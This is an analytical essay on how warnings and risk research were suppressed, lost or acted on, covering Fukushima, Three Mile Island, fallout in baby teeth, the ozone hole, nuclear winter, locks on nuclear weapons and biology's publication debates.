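In 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts warned that a large tsunami could begin anywhere along a deep trench off Japan's Pacific coast. In 2008 engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated that the water from such a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The company had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, and the ground around four of the plant's six reactors was 10 metres above the sea. That July Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, decided not to begin protective work and instead to ask a civil engineering society to study the calculation method. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to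 Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the site and cut the power to the cooling systems, causing three reactors to melt down.

About 150,000 people left their homes. Radiation killed few people, if any, but more than 2,000 people in the prefecture died from the hardships of the disaster and evacuation, many of them elderly.

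The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, which interviewed more than 1,000 people. Mother Jones' *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal* (2012) reports that the commission blamed the Fukushima accident on "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident* adds that the commission called the relationship between NISA and TEPCO "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator served the company it was supposed to control.

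The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but NISA did not order any specific protection. A second safety body had told power companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States ordered its nuclear plants to prepare for the loss of large areas of a site. American officials shared these measures with NISA, which kept them secret. The commission concluded that the measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

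It is uncertain whether suppressing the 2008 estimate contributed to the disaster. The panel's warning was public, so the company had concealed only what it meant for one plant. Experts disagreed about the warning. Criminal courts acquitted Muto and another executive, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. In a separate case in 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable. It reasoned that a sea wall built to the estimate would probably not have kept the tsunami out, because the tsunami was larger than predicted and came from a wider range of directions. Such a wall might also have taken about four years to build.

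One judge dissented from the 2022 ruling, arguing that the company could also have made buildings watertight. Installing watertight doors or putting a spare generator on higher ground would have been quicker than building a wall. Further down the coast, the owner of the Tokai plant had acted on a newer local estimate and raised the wall around its seawater pumps to 6.1 metres. The tsunami there reached about 5.4 metres. Water came through an unfinished part of the wall and disabled one pump, but the others kept working and the reactor cooled safely. Tokai shows that a company could act on an uncertain forecast before scientists had agreed on it, but the wave there was much smaller, so the comparison doesn't prove that Fukushima could have escaped.

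### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 began with a leak that engineers had warned about. No state secret, official doctrine or threat had stopped them from giving the warning. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, traced the warnings to an incident at another plant.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators saw the water level rising in one tank, wrongly concluded that the reactor had plenty of water, and reduced the emergency supply. They closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so nothing serious happened. Several people saw how much worse it could have been:

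- In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake.
- Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made the reactors at both plants, urged the company to give operators clearer instructions.
- In April 1978 the manufacturer received a similar analysis from an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. It took nine months to reply.

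None of these warnings reached the companies that ran the reactors. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the senior engineer's memorandum "fell between the cracks". The manufacturer also knew that such valves had stuck open nine times before at its plants, but did not tell its customers. At Three Mile Island the valve stuck open, and a light in the control room wrongly indicated that it had closed. The operators cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the core melted.

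The commission thought that heeding the engineer's warning could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. The causal link is stronger than at Fukushima because the remedy was a few sentences of instructions, which the manufacturer could have sent out immediately. Even then, the instructions might not have reached the plant's operators. People without nuclear training sorted the reports from other plants, the reports could take months to reach the training department, and operators had one two-hour class a year on them.

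An official reactor safety study published in 1974 made little difference, even though it found that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which regulators concentrated. The NRC did not use the study systematically. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later noted that, by the study's figures, such an accident should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

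The information failed to reach the operators at Three Mile Island almost as completely as at Chernobyl, but the accident did far less harm because the containment building held nearly all the dangerous material. Openness made more difference afterwards. Kemeny's commission published its findings within seven months, and by the end of the year American power companies had set up an institute to share experience between plants. The Soviet Union took more than five years to produce a full public account of Chernobyl.

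### What stopped the warnings

The warnings failed for four different reasons, and a remedy for one would often have done nothing for another.

| Obstacle | Clearest case | What might have helped | Where the same remedy would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secrecy | Leningrad, 1975 | Telling everyone who ran the same type of reactor | Fukushima, where the operator already had the estimate |
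| Enforced doctrine | Soviet genetics | Posts and funds that the party did not control | Three Mile Island, where nobody had banned the engineers' view |
| A promoter that also regulates | The Atomic Energy Commission | A separate regulator | Three Mile Island, where a separate regulator also lost the warning |
| Failure to pass information on | Three Mile Island | A named person who must answer each warning | Soviet genetics, where the leaders had heard the objections and rejected them |

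Most of the disasters had more than one cause. At Chernobyl, the Leningrad accident was kept secret, a weak regulator let the designers ignore the problem with the control rods, and the 1984 notice was lost in much the same way as the American engineers' memoranda. Only the secrecy was clearly suppression. Suppression can be difficult to tell from neglect, because a manager who doesn't want to hear a warning can leave it unanswered. The manufacturer's nine-month silence could have been either.

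Enforced doctrine probably does the most lasting damage. A secret report still exists, and somebody may release it, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1973. But when officials destroy a field, nobody does the research, and training new researchers takes years.

### Critics who were wrong

These cases make suppressed critics look more reliable than they are. Suppose officials dismiss 100 warnings, 10 of which are correct. If five of the correct warnings are followed by disasters that lead to public inquiries, and people remember only two of the 90 mistaken ones, the historical record will contain seven dismissed warnings, five of them correct. A reader would conclude that dismissed warnings are correct about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

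Sternglass is one of the mistaken critics people remember, and his estimate was about a hundred times Tamplin's. Lysenko also began as an outsider who accused established scientists of ignoring him, so a rule that always favoured the dissenter would have favoured him in 1930. He became dangerous when the state exempted his claims from criticism, so even a correct doctrine would need critics who were free to test it.

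Nobody can therefore act on every warning, but passing one on usually takes much less time and money than acting on it. TEPCO would have had to spend years and a great deal of money building a seawall against a tsunami that might never have come. Babcock & Wilcox only had to send its customers a letter, and if the engineer had been wrong, the operators would have lost the few minutes they spent reading it.

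## Which research has reduced a danger, and was it open or secret?

Some warnings reach people who act on them. Around 1960 scientists measured nuclear fallout in children's teeth, and in 1985 others reported a hole in the ozone layer. Both findings helped the case for treaties. In 1983 a third group calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze the continents, though scientists still argue about how bad the effect would be. All three groups published their findings. Two other groups worked in secret. One studied whether an atomic bomb could set the air on fire, and the other studied how to stop a single person from setting off a nuclear weapon.

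### Fallout in baby teeth

Open-air nuclear tests scattered strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs like calcium and stores in bones and teeth. UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* describes how fallout from Nevada blew east towards St. Louis, fell on pastures and reached children through cows' milk.

In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar pointed out in *Nature* that baby teeth would keep a record of the strontium a child had absorbed. Most of a baby tooth forms before the first birthday, and the child sheds it six or more years later with much of the strontium still inside. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis, decided to collect teeth on a large scale. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, the federal Public Health Service awarded the committee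 several large grants in 1959 for a laboratory at Washington University's dental school.

Parents posted the teeth with a note of where and when the child was born and whether the mother had breastfed. A single tooth held very little strontium, so the laboratory measured teeth from similar children in batches. It published its first results in *Science* in 1961. The Vintage News' *Why Scientists Collected Radioactive Baby Teeth During the Cold War* (2022) reports that strontium-90 rose in children born after heavy testing began in 1953, and that bottle-fed children had the most. That fits with strontium reaching children through cow's milk, because a nursing mother's body filters out some of it before it reaches the baby. *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (Mangano, Gaus and colleagues, 2023) notes that the survey eventually collected over 300,000 teeth.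 Strontium-90 levels fell sharply once large atmospheric tests had ended.

The Atomic Energy Commission had studied the same danger in secret. From 1953 its Project Sunshine measured strontium-90 in human bones, including those of stillborn babies, often without the families' knowledge. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby complained to colleagues that they could not get enough samples. The St. Louis committee got far more by asking for them publicly, so openness helped it gather data as well as spread the results.

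Accounts of the survey's political effect vary. The UNC school credits its findings with "leading to the signing" of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth* says only that President Kennedy cited the findings at the signing. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) credit the survey with a role in the treaty's ratification.

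The strongest claim relies on a result that came too late for Kennedy to see. The survey's best-known finding is that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950, but the children born in 1963 only began to lose their teeth in about 1969. The evidence available in 1963 was a smaller rise among children born in the early to mid-1950s.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, the Washington University physician Eric Reiss presented the survey's results to the Senate in support of the treaty. But the treaty needed 66 votes and passed 80 to 19, so at least 15 supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both governments the year before, and the treaty let them keep testing underground. The survey more plausibly helped by making parents worry about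 fallout. When Kennedy defended the treaty on television in July 1963, he spoke of children "with cancer in their bones".

The survey measured how much strontium children's teeth had absorbed, but not how many children would fall ill. The treaty did little to reduce the risk of nuclear war, since both sides kept building weapons, but it greatly reduced fallout, the danger the survey had measured.

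### The ozone layer

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the air wherever he looked, using a very sensitive detector that he had invented. He saw no hazard in them. Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, heard of the measurements and wondered where the gases ended up. He and Mario Molina worked out that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which then react with ozone (O₃):

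Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom unchanged, ready to react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Rowland paid for the work from an existing grant from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was treating its own critics badly but had no stake in spray cans.

DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, called Molina and Rowland's theory that the chemicals destroy ozone unproven, but it promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they were a threat to health. Manufacturers also paid university scientists to study the question, and some of those studies supported the theory. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences endorsed its basic claims. Americans had already begun to buy fewer spray cans, and the government banned most uses of CFCs in them in 1978.

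After that, the academy's estimate of the eventual loss of ozone fell for a while, from about 16% in 1979 to between 5% and 9% in 1982, and to between 2% and 4% in 1984. Chemists had measured some of the reactions better, but the standard models still left one out, so every group that used them missed it. In the Antarctic winter, chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of icy clouds, and when sunlight returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone very quickly.

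The British Antarctic Survey found the ozone hole with old and fairly cheap instruments. It had monitored ozone since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, and spring values had been falling since the mid-1970s. Jonathan Shanklin recalls in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* that part of his job was to check the readings from Halley, a base on the Antarctic coast. He, Joe Farman and Brian Gardiner reported in *Nature* in May 1985 that October ozone over Halley had dropped by more than a third.

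NASA's satellites covered the whole continent. Members of the NASA team have said that they noticed the low readings in 1984 but were still checking them when the British paper came out, partly because a ground station at the South Pole had wrongly reported normal values. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, disputes the popular story that NASA missed the hole because its software discarded the low readings. Once the British paper appeared, NASA could quickly confirm that the hole covered most of Antarctica. Evidence from two institutions using different instruments was much harder to dismiss than evidence from either alone.

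MercoPress (2025) reports an estimate by the consultants Deloitte that without this discovery the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs, might have come up to ten years later. This is a guess, and there are reasons to think it is too high. Governments had signed a framework agreement on the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before the paper. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the hole played no part in the talks because nobody yet knew its cause. The flights that firmly tied it to chlorine took place in August and September 1987, and their results came out after governments had signed the Protocol. But voters and ministers had seen pictures of the hole, so it may have influenced the outcome even if negotiators didn't discuss it.

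The original Montreal Protocol required only that CFC production fall by half. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. Governments later agreed to a full phase-out. According to *30 years of healing the ozone layer* (2017), the protocol was the first treaty that every member of the United Nations ratified. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, which makes this the clearest case of open research reducing a global danger. Luck also helped, since a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and the larger ones could hope to profit from the replacements.

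### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, *Science* published a paper by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan (known as TTAPS). They calculated that smoke from cities burned in a large nuclear war would block so much sunlight that inland temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25°C, even in summer. Some of them had previously studied how dust storms cool the surface of Mars. Three worked for NASA and Turco worked for a defence contractor, so four of the five depended on government money when they produced this unwelcome result.

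Sagan, already famous for his television series about astronomy, announced the findings in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, almost two months before the paper appeared. A conference in Washington the next day included a satellite link to scientists in Moscow. About a hundred scientists had examined the work at a closed meeting that spring, but most of the field first heard of it from the press. Critics accused Sagan of using unfinished science to campaign against nuclear weapons.

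In 1983, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences ran their own calculation and also found severe cooling. Their model improved on the TTAPS group's by including winds and oceans. But they had adapted it from an American climate model and took their smoke figures from the TTAPS group, so an error in those figures would make both calculations wrong.

By 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had used a more realistic model to find a summer cooling of roughly 12°C over land in the northern middle latitudes. Warmth from the oceans explained much of the difference from earlier estimates. People called this a "nuclear autumn", though Thompson and Schneider still thought it could ruin harvests.

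The dispute has lasted because the answer depends on a chain of uncertain quantities. The amount of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere is roughly

soot = material burned × share that becomes soot × share that rises high enough

If, for illustration, each of the three quantities could be three times higher or lower than its best estimate, their product could be 27 times higher or lower. That is the difference between a disaster for the whole planet and an effect that would be hard to detect. Nobody can run the experiment, and some of the data on weapons and their targets are secret.

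Funding for nuclear winter research largely ended with the Cold War. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and others returned to the subject in the 2000s with modern climate models and concluded that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could damage harvests around the world. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that much less soot would rise high enough to affect the climate than Robock and Toon's group had estimated, and the two groups still disagree.

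In 2021 Congress asked the National Academies for a review. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) describes it as limited to atmospheric effects other than fallout. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found large gaps in knowledge at every stage between the explosions and their effects on climate. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same assumptions and compare the results. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* adds that the committee wanted researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases. This advice deserves scrutiny because the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, paid for the study. The advice is sensible if earlier studies neglected likelier wars, but extreme cases matter most to anyone worried about human survival.

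The UN General Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) set up the UN's own inquiry, a panel of 21 scientists, by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. In an earlier committee vote, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion*, France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against the panel and the United States abstained. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that China was the only nuclear power in favour. BritCham Singapore's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel* quotes the British government's reason, that nobody needs a panel to know that nuclear war would be devastating. That reason misses the point of the research, which is to find out whether people would starve in countries that no bomb had hit.

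The Secretary-General appointed the panel's members in July 2025, and they serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. The panel is due to report in 2027. The last United Nations study of this kind dates from 1988.

It is uncertain whether research on nuclear winter has reduced any danger. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had strongly motivated him to act. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since its peak in 1986, but mostly because the Cold War ended. The Reagan administration, unlike many campaigners, argued that the prospect of nuclear winter made it more important to deter war and build missile defences.

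### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller suggested that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to cross the country by train to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes Compton's recollection that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

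Hans Bethe, another member of the group, checked the calculation and found that Teller had made unjustified assumptions. Teller soon agreed. Bethe was not worried even before he did the sums. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in an interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

The argument compares two rates. Fusion heats the air, and the hot air loses energy as radiation. The physicists called the ratio the safety factor:

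safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

The reaction can spread only if the safety factor is below 1. In a secret report of August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react almost whenever they touch. Even so, the lowest safety factor they found was about 1.6, at temperatures far higher than a bomb of the time could produce in the air.

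The historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, that this report is dated a year after the first nuclear test, so it may not contain the argument that the physicists had relied on. He also notes that its conclusion describes some other kind of burning as still a "distant possibility", and describes more work as highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

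According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton and Oppenheimer had agreed in 1942 that experiments were needed, but when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator for such measurements in the early 1950s. The measurements showed that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed. The young physicists who took them were not told why anyone wanted them. They therefore had no reason to prefer a reassuring answer, but they also could not have noticed if their superiors had asked the wrong question.

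Ord criticises the wartime check because no outsider reviewed it, the scientists badly wanted the bomb to be usable, and a few people in one country decided for everyone else that the checking was good enough. He suggests that even a secret project could have had a red team and a second team working independently. He also thinks the chance of a major error should have been below 1%, and doubts that it was, because scientists at Los Alamos later got the yield of Castle Bravo badly wrong.

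The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had been willing to accept a three-in-a-million risk of disaster, though physicists have disputed her account. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that would mean about 6,900 expected deaths. If the argument for safety had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.03% to keep the total risk below three in a million. Nobody at Los Alamos appears to have estimated that chance.

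The closed group still got the right answer, but it had two advantages. Any member could raise an absurd-sounding fear with the director, who could take it to a man with the power to stop the work. The group also relied on open science. Bethe had worked out before the war how stars produce their energy, and the method for calculating fusion rates came from a 1938 paper by Teller and George Gamow. A secret project in a field with no published theory would have been in a much weaker position.

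Open debate slowly strengthened the case that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the air or the oceans. In March 1946, before a planned underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman objected that the argument for safety looked weak to an outsider. Bethe answered such fears that month in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived them in the same magazine and asked for a modern computer calculation. Bethe and others dismissed his alarm, but in 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a study concluding that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to set it off. Dudley was wrong about the danger, but his complaint seems to have prompted a better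 argument for safety than the one the government had relied on for thirty years.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

During the 1950s the United States spread thousands of nuclear weapons among its own bases and those of its allies. Fred Iklé was a sociologist at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. He studied what might happen if one of these weapons went off by accident or without orders. In a memoir reprinted on the blog Isegoria, he recalled that sometimes a single airman might have had access to a weapon.

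The study had to estimate the chance of something that had never happened. Officers could point to years without an accidental nuclear explosion, but the statistician Albert Madansky, who worked with Iklé, knew that a clean record does not make a risk zero. Suppose that a weapon has been moved or serviced *n* times without an explosion, and that every possible accident rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of getting through another *m* occasions safely is then

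P(no explosion) = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

If very high accident rates are assumed to be as likely as very low ones, then after 10,000 safe occasions the chance of another 10,000 without an accident is about 50%. That is much too low for a well-designed weapon, and a more favourable assumption gives better odds. But a clean record alone cannot show that the weapons are safe enough, especially if their number is growing quickly.

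*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed fitting nuclear weapons with locks, and with sensors that would keep a warhead from firing outside the conditions of an authorised attack. The government kept the study secret. Saboteurs would have learned from a published version which weapons one person could set off, and adding the locks and sensors did not require the public's help.

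Nobody acted on the idea of putting locks on weapons across the arsenal until members of Congress saw the problem first-hand. In December 1960 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme, toured bases in Europe. At one base, American bombs hung from fighter planes with German markings and pilots, and one young American soldier with a rifle stood guard. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist on the tour, asked engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the weapons' non-nuclear parts, whether they could build a coded lock. In its secret report, the committee questioned whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of such weapons, according to a summary that OpEdNews reprints.

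The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the weapons were safe enough given the need to use them quickly. Kennedy overruled them. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records his decision to buy locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The locks, which became known as permissive action links, prevent a crew from arming a weapon without the right code.

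It is hard to tell how much Iklé's study contributed to this. Bellovin (2004) describes control over allies as the original motive for the locks, while Iklé had also worried about disturbed or disloyal Americans. Agnew and the committee might have reached the same idea without him. But every step from the study to Kennedy's order took place among people with security clearances, so the work was secret regardless of who deserves the credit.

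The locks dealt with unauthorised use but could do little about accidents. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. A lock would not necessarily have helped, because heat or impact can bypass a code. Fixing the weapons' electrical faults took much longer, and the Sandia engineer Robert Peurifoy had to press his superiors about them for years.

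Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to check that people used the locks properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the launch codes for Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that entering them would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this, and outsiders cannot settle such a dispute even decades later.

In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, revealed in a speech that the locks existed but kept their design secret. He did so partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would build its own. Bohr had wanted this kind of openness between rivals.

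### Comparing the five

| Case | Who paid | Independence | Data | Publication | Who could act, and how they heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout | Public Health Service | High: a university and a citizens' group | Teeth from the public | Journals and the press | President and Senate, through public pressure and testimony |
| Ozone | American and British governments | High: the researchers sold no CFCs | The researchers' own measurements | Journals | Governments and a few companies, through the press and expert panels |
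| Nuclear winter | Mainly the American government | Mixed: university, NASA and defence staff | Incomplete, partly secret | Magazine first, then a journal | Leaders of nuclear powers, with no direct route |
| Burning atmosphere | The bomb project | Low | No measurements before the first test | None before the first test | Compton, in person |
| Weapon locks | Air Force, then the weapons laboratories | Low to moderate | Secret records and visits to bases | None until the decision was made | Kennedy, through Congress and advisers |

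Governments paid for nearly all of this research, both open and secret, so public funding did not determine which kind it was. It mattered more whether the findings could embarrass the agency paying for them. Neither the Public Health Service, which did not test bombs, nor the Atomic Energy Commission, which did not sell refrigerators, was responsible for the danger it paid to study. The Air Force is the exception, since it paid for a study that might have shown its own weapons to be badly guarded. But secrecy made it easier for the Air Force to use the findings without admitting anything in public.

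The weapon locks show that research can reduce a danger without being published. Unauthorised use was a real danger, the locks made it harder, and nobody had published the research that led to them. The research on whether the atmosphere could ignite is weaker evidence because there turned out to be no danger to reduce. It shows that a closed group can answer a hard question correctly, but we cannot infer from one success how often closed groups do so.

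The work on the locks was not published, but it had critics from outside the chain of command. Iklé worked at RAND, Agnew worked at a laboratory and the congressmen answered to voters, so none of them needed an officer's approval for promotion. They could examine the weapons or the records themselves, and their findings went to a president who wanted to keep control of nuclear weapons and could order a remedy himself. The Soviet reactor designers also worked in secret, but they had none of these advantages. Even the joint committee, whose members had gone to see the bombs in 1960, was much less useful in 1965, when it had to rely on Glenn Seaborg's vague summary of how many people a reactor accident might kill.

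The people who could act on the three open findings were spread across many organisations, and some of them did not want to hear the findings. A secret memorandum to an official would not have been enough to fix the ozone layer. Publishing also added little danger, because nobody can make a weapon from a measurement of teeth or ozone. A list of badly guarded bombs is more dangerous to publish, and Iklé's study would have been dangerous in a newspaper even though it was meant to make people safer.

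### Did publication win the scientific argument or the political one?

Openness mattered in fallout research mainly for political reasons. The Atomic Energy Commission's own scientists already knew that strontium-90 was building up in human bones, and a larger secret programme could have measured it well enough. But the commission also ran the tests and assured the public that they were harmless. Parents who had sent their own children's teeth to a laboratory were less willing to believe the commission.

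The ozone researchers needed publication both to understand the danger and to reduce it. Rowland began from Lovelock's measurements, the National Academy corrected its estimates as other chemists improved the data, and the decisive observation came from a small British team that nobody would have thought to give access to secret research. A secret American programme that relied on the standard models would probably have concluded in 1984 that the problem was minor. The treaty also required publication, because governments had to persuade rival companies in many countries to stop making CFCs at the same time. If DuPont had discovered the danger privately and simply stopped production, its competitors would have taken its customers.

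Nuclear winter shows that the two arguments can interfere with each other. Publication let Thompson and Schneider correct the first estimates within three years, which secrecy would have made much harder. But Sagan had already publicized the most frightening version, so when the estimates came down, many people concluded that the whole idea was wrong. Politicians lost interest while the scientific question was still open, and the research lost its funding.

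## How has biology decided what may be published?

In most of the nuclear cases, a government owned the dangerous knowledge from the start and had to decide whether to release it. Biologists mostly work in universities and publish by default, so someone has to decide to withhold a result. The United States government can rarely compel them to do so. A 1985 presidential directive made classification the normal means of restricting basic research that the government funds. Otherwise, officials can advise authors and journals or refuse to fund the work.

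### The 1974 pause and Asilomar

In 1973 biologists found a practical way to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that the altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter in *Science* that asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. Berg had already postponed an experiment of his own after a colleague objected. The committee also called for an international meeting, which took place in Pacific Grove, California, on 24–27 February 1975, according to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues.

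About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, attended the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Nearly all agreed that the research could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), recommended both physical barriers and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. A few experiments had to wait for better containment. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the scientists it funded.

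The Asilomar agreement restricted experiments but not publication. This suited the danger people had in mind, the accidental escape of bacteria, because published results help other laboratories take care. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, so nobody there had to consider whether open publication would help a weapons programme. Soviet scientists attended, and in those same years their government was secretly starting to use genetic engineering in such a programme.

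Writing in *The Scientist* 25 years later, Eugene Russo described the participants in the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as an elite group of scientists, policymakers and journalists. Few specialists in infectious disease took part, and nobody represented laboratory technicians or people who lived near the laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause on research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents heard both sides. The panel let the work go ahead with some extra precautions, so laypeople could at least reach a usable decision on a technical subject.

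The estimate of the risk changed in 1977, when the missing specialists, experts on infectious disease, concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then carried out one of the feared experiments under strict containment and found that it was less dangerous than working with the natural virus. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no approval in advance. No known epidemic has come from this work. That could mean either that the precautions worked or that the fear was exaggerated, but the second is more likely because there was still no known epidemic after the rules were relaxed.

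These rules have been revised often and still apply. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and requires less paperwork for low-risk work. According to a table of the changes from NIH (2026), the new policy would also cover natural microbes that cause human disease, which the current rules cover only when they are genetically modified.

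### The bird flu papers, 2011–12

Asilomar left open what to do with a dangerous result. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both.

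- In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The health department agreed and passed on the advice, which did not bind the journals.
- In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. It lasted a year.
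- In February a meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO), made up largely of flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.
- On 29–30 March the board read revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, as CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012) reports, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's.
- In April the health secretary accepted the new advice. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

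Between December and March, Fouchier explained that ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had not died of it, a point many readers of his first version had missed. The board also heard more about how health officials could use the results, which Kawaoka thought had influenced the decision, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The board still saw a risk of misuse, but "the additional information changed the board's risk-benefit calculation", as quoted in CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

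The board could also no longer rely on its compromise of publishing with some details withheld. Its December advice assumed that somebody would pass those details to the health officials and scientists who needed them, but no system existed for doing so. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* cites American and Dutch export rules as one obstacle. American rules generally exempt publicly available research, so sharing a paper only with selected readers could require a licence even if publishing it in full would not. Withholding details would also have strained a 2011 agreement under which countries share flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Fouchier had started from an Indonesian virus, so Indonesia could reasonably expect to see his results.

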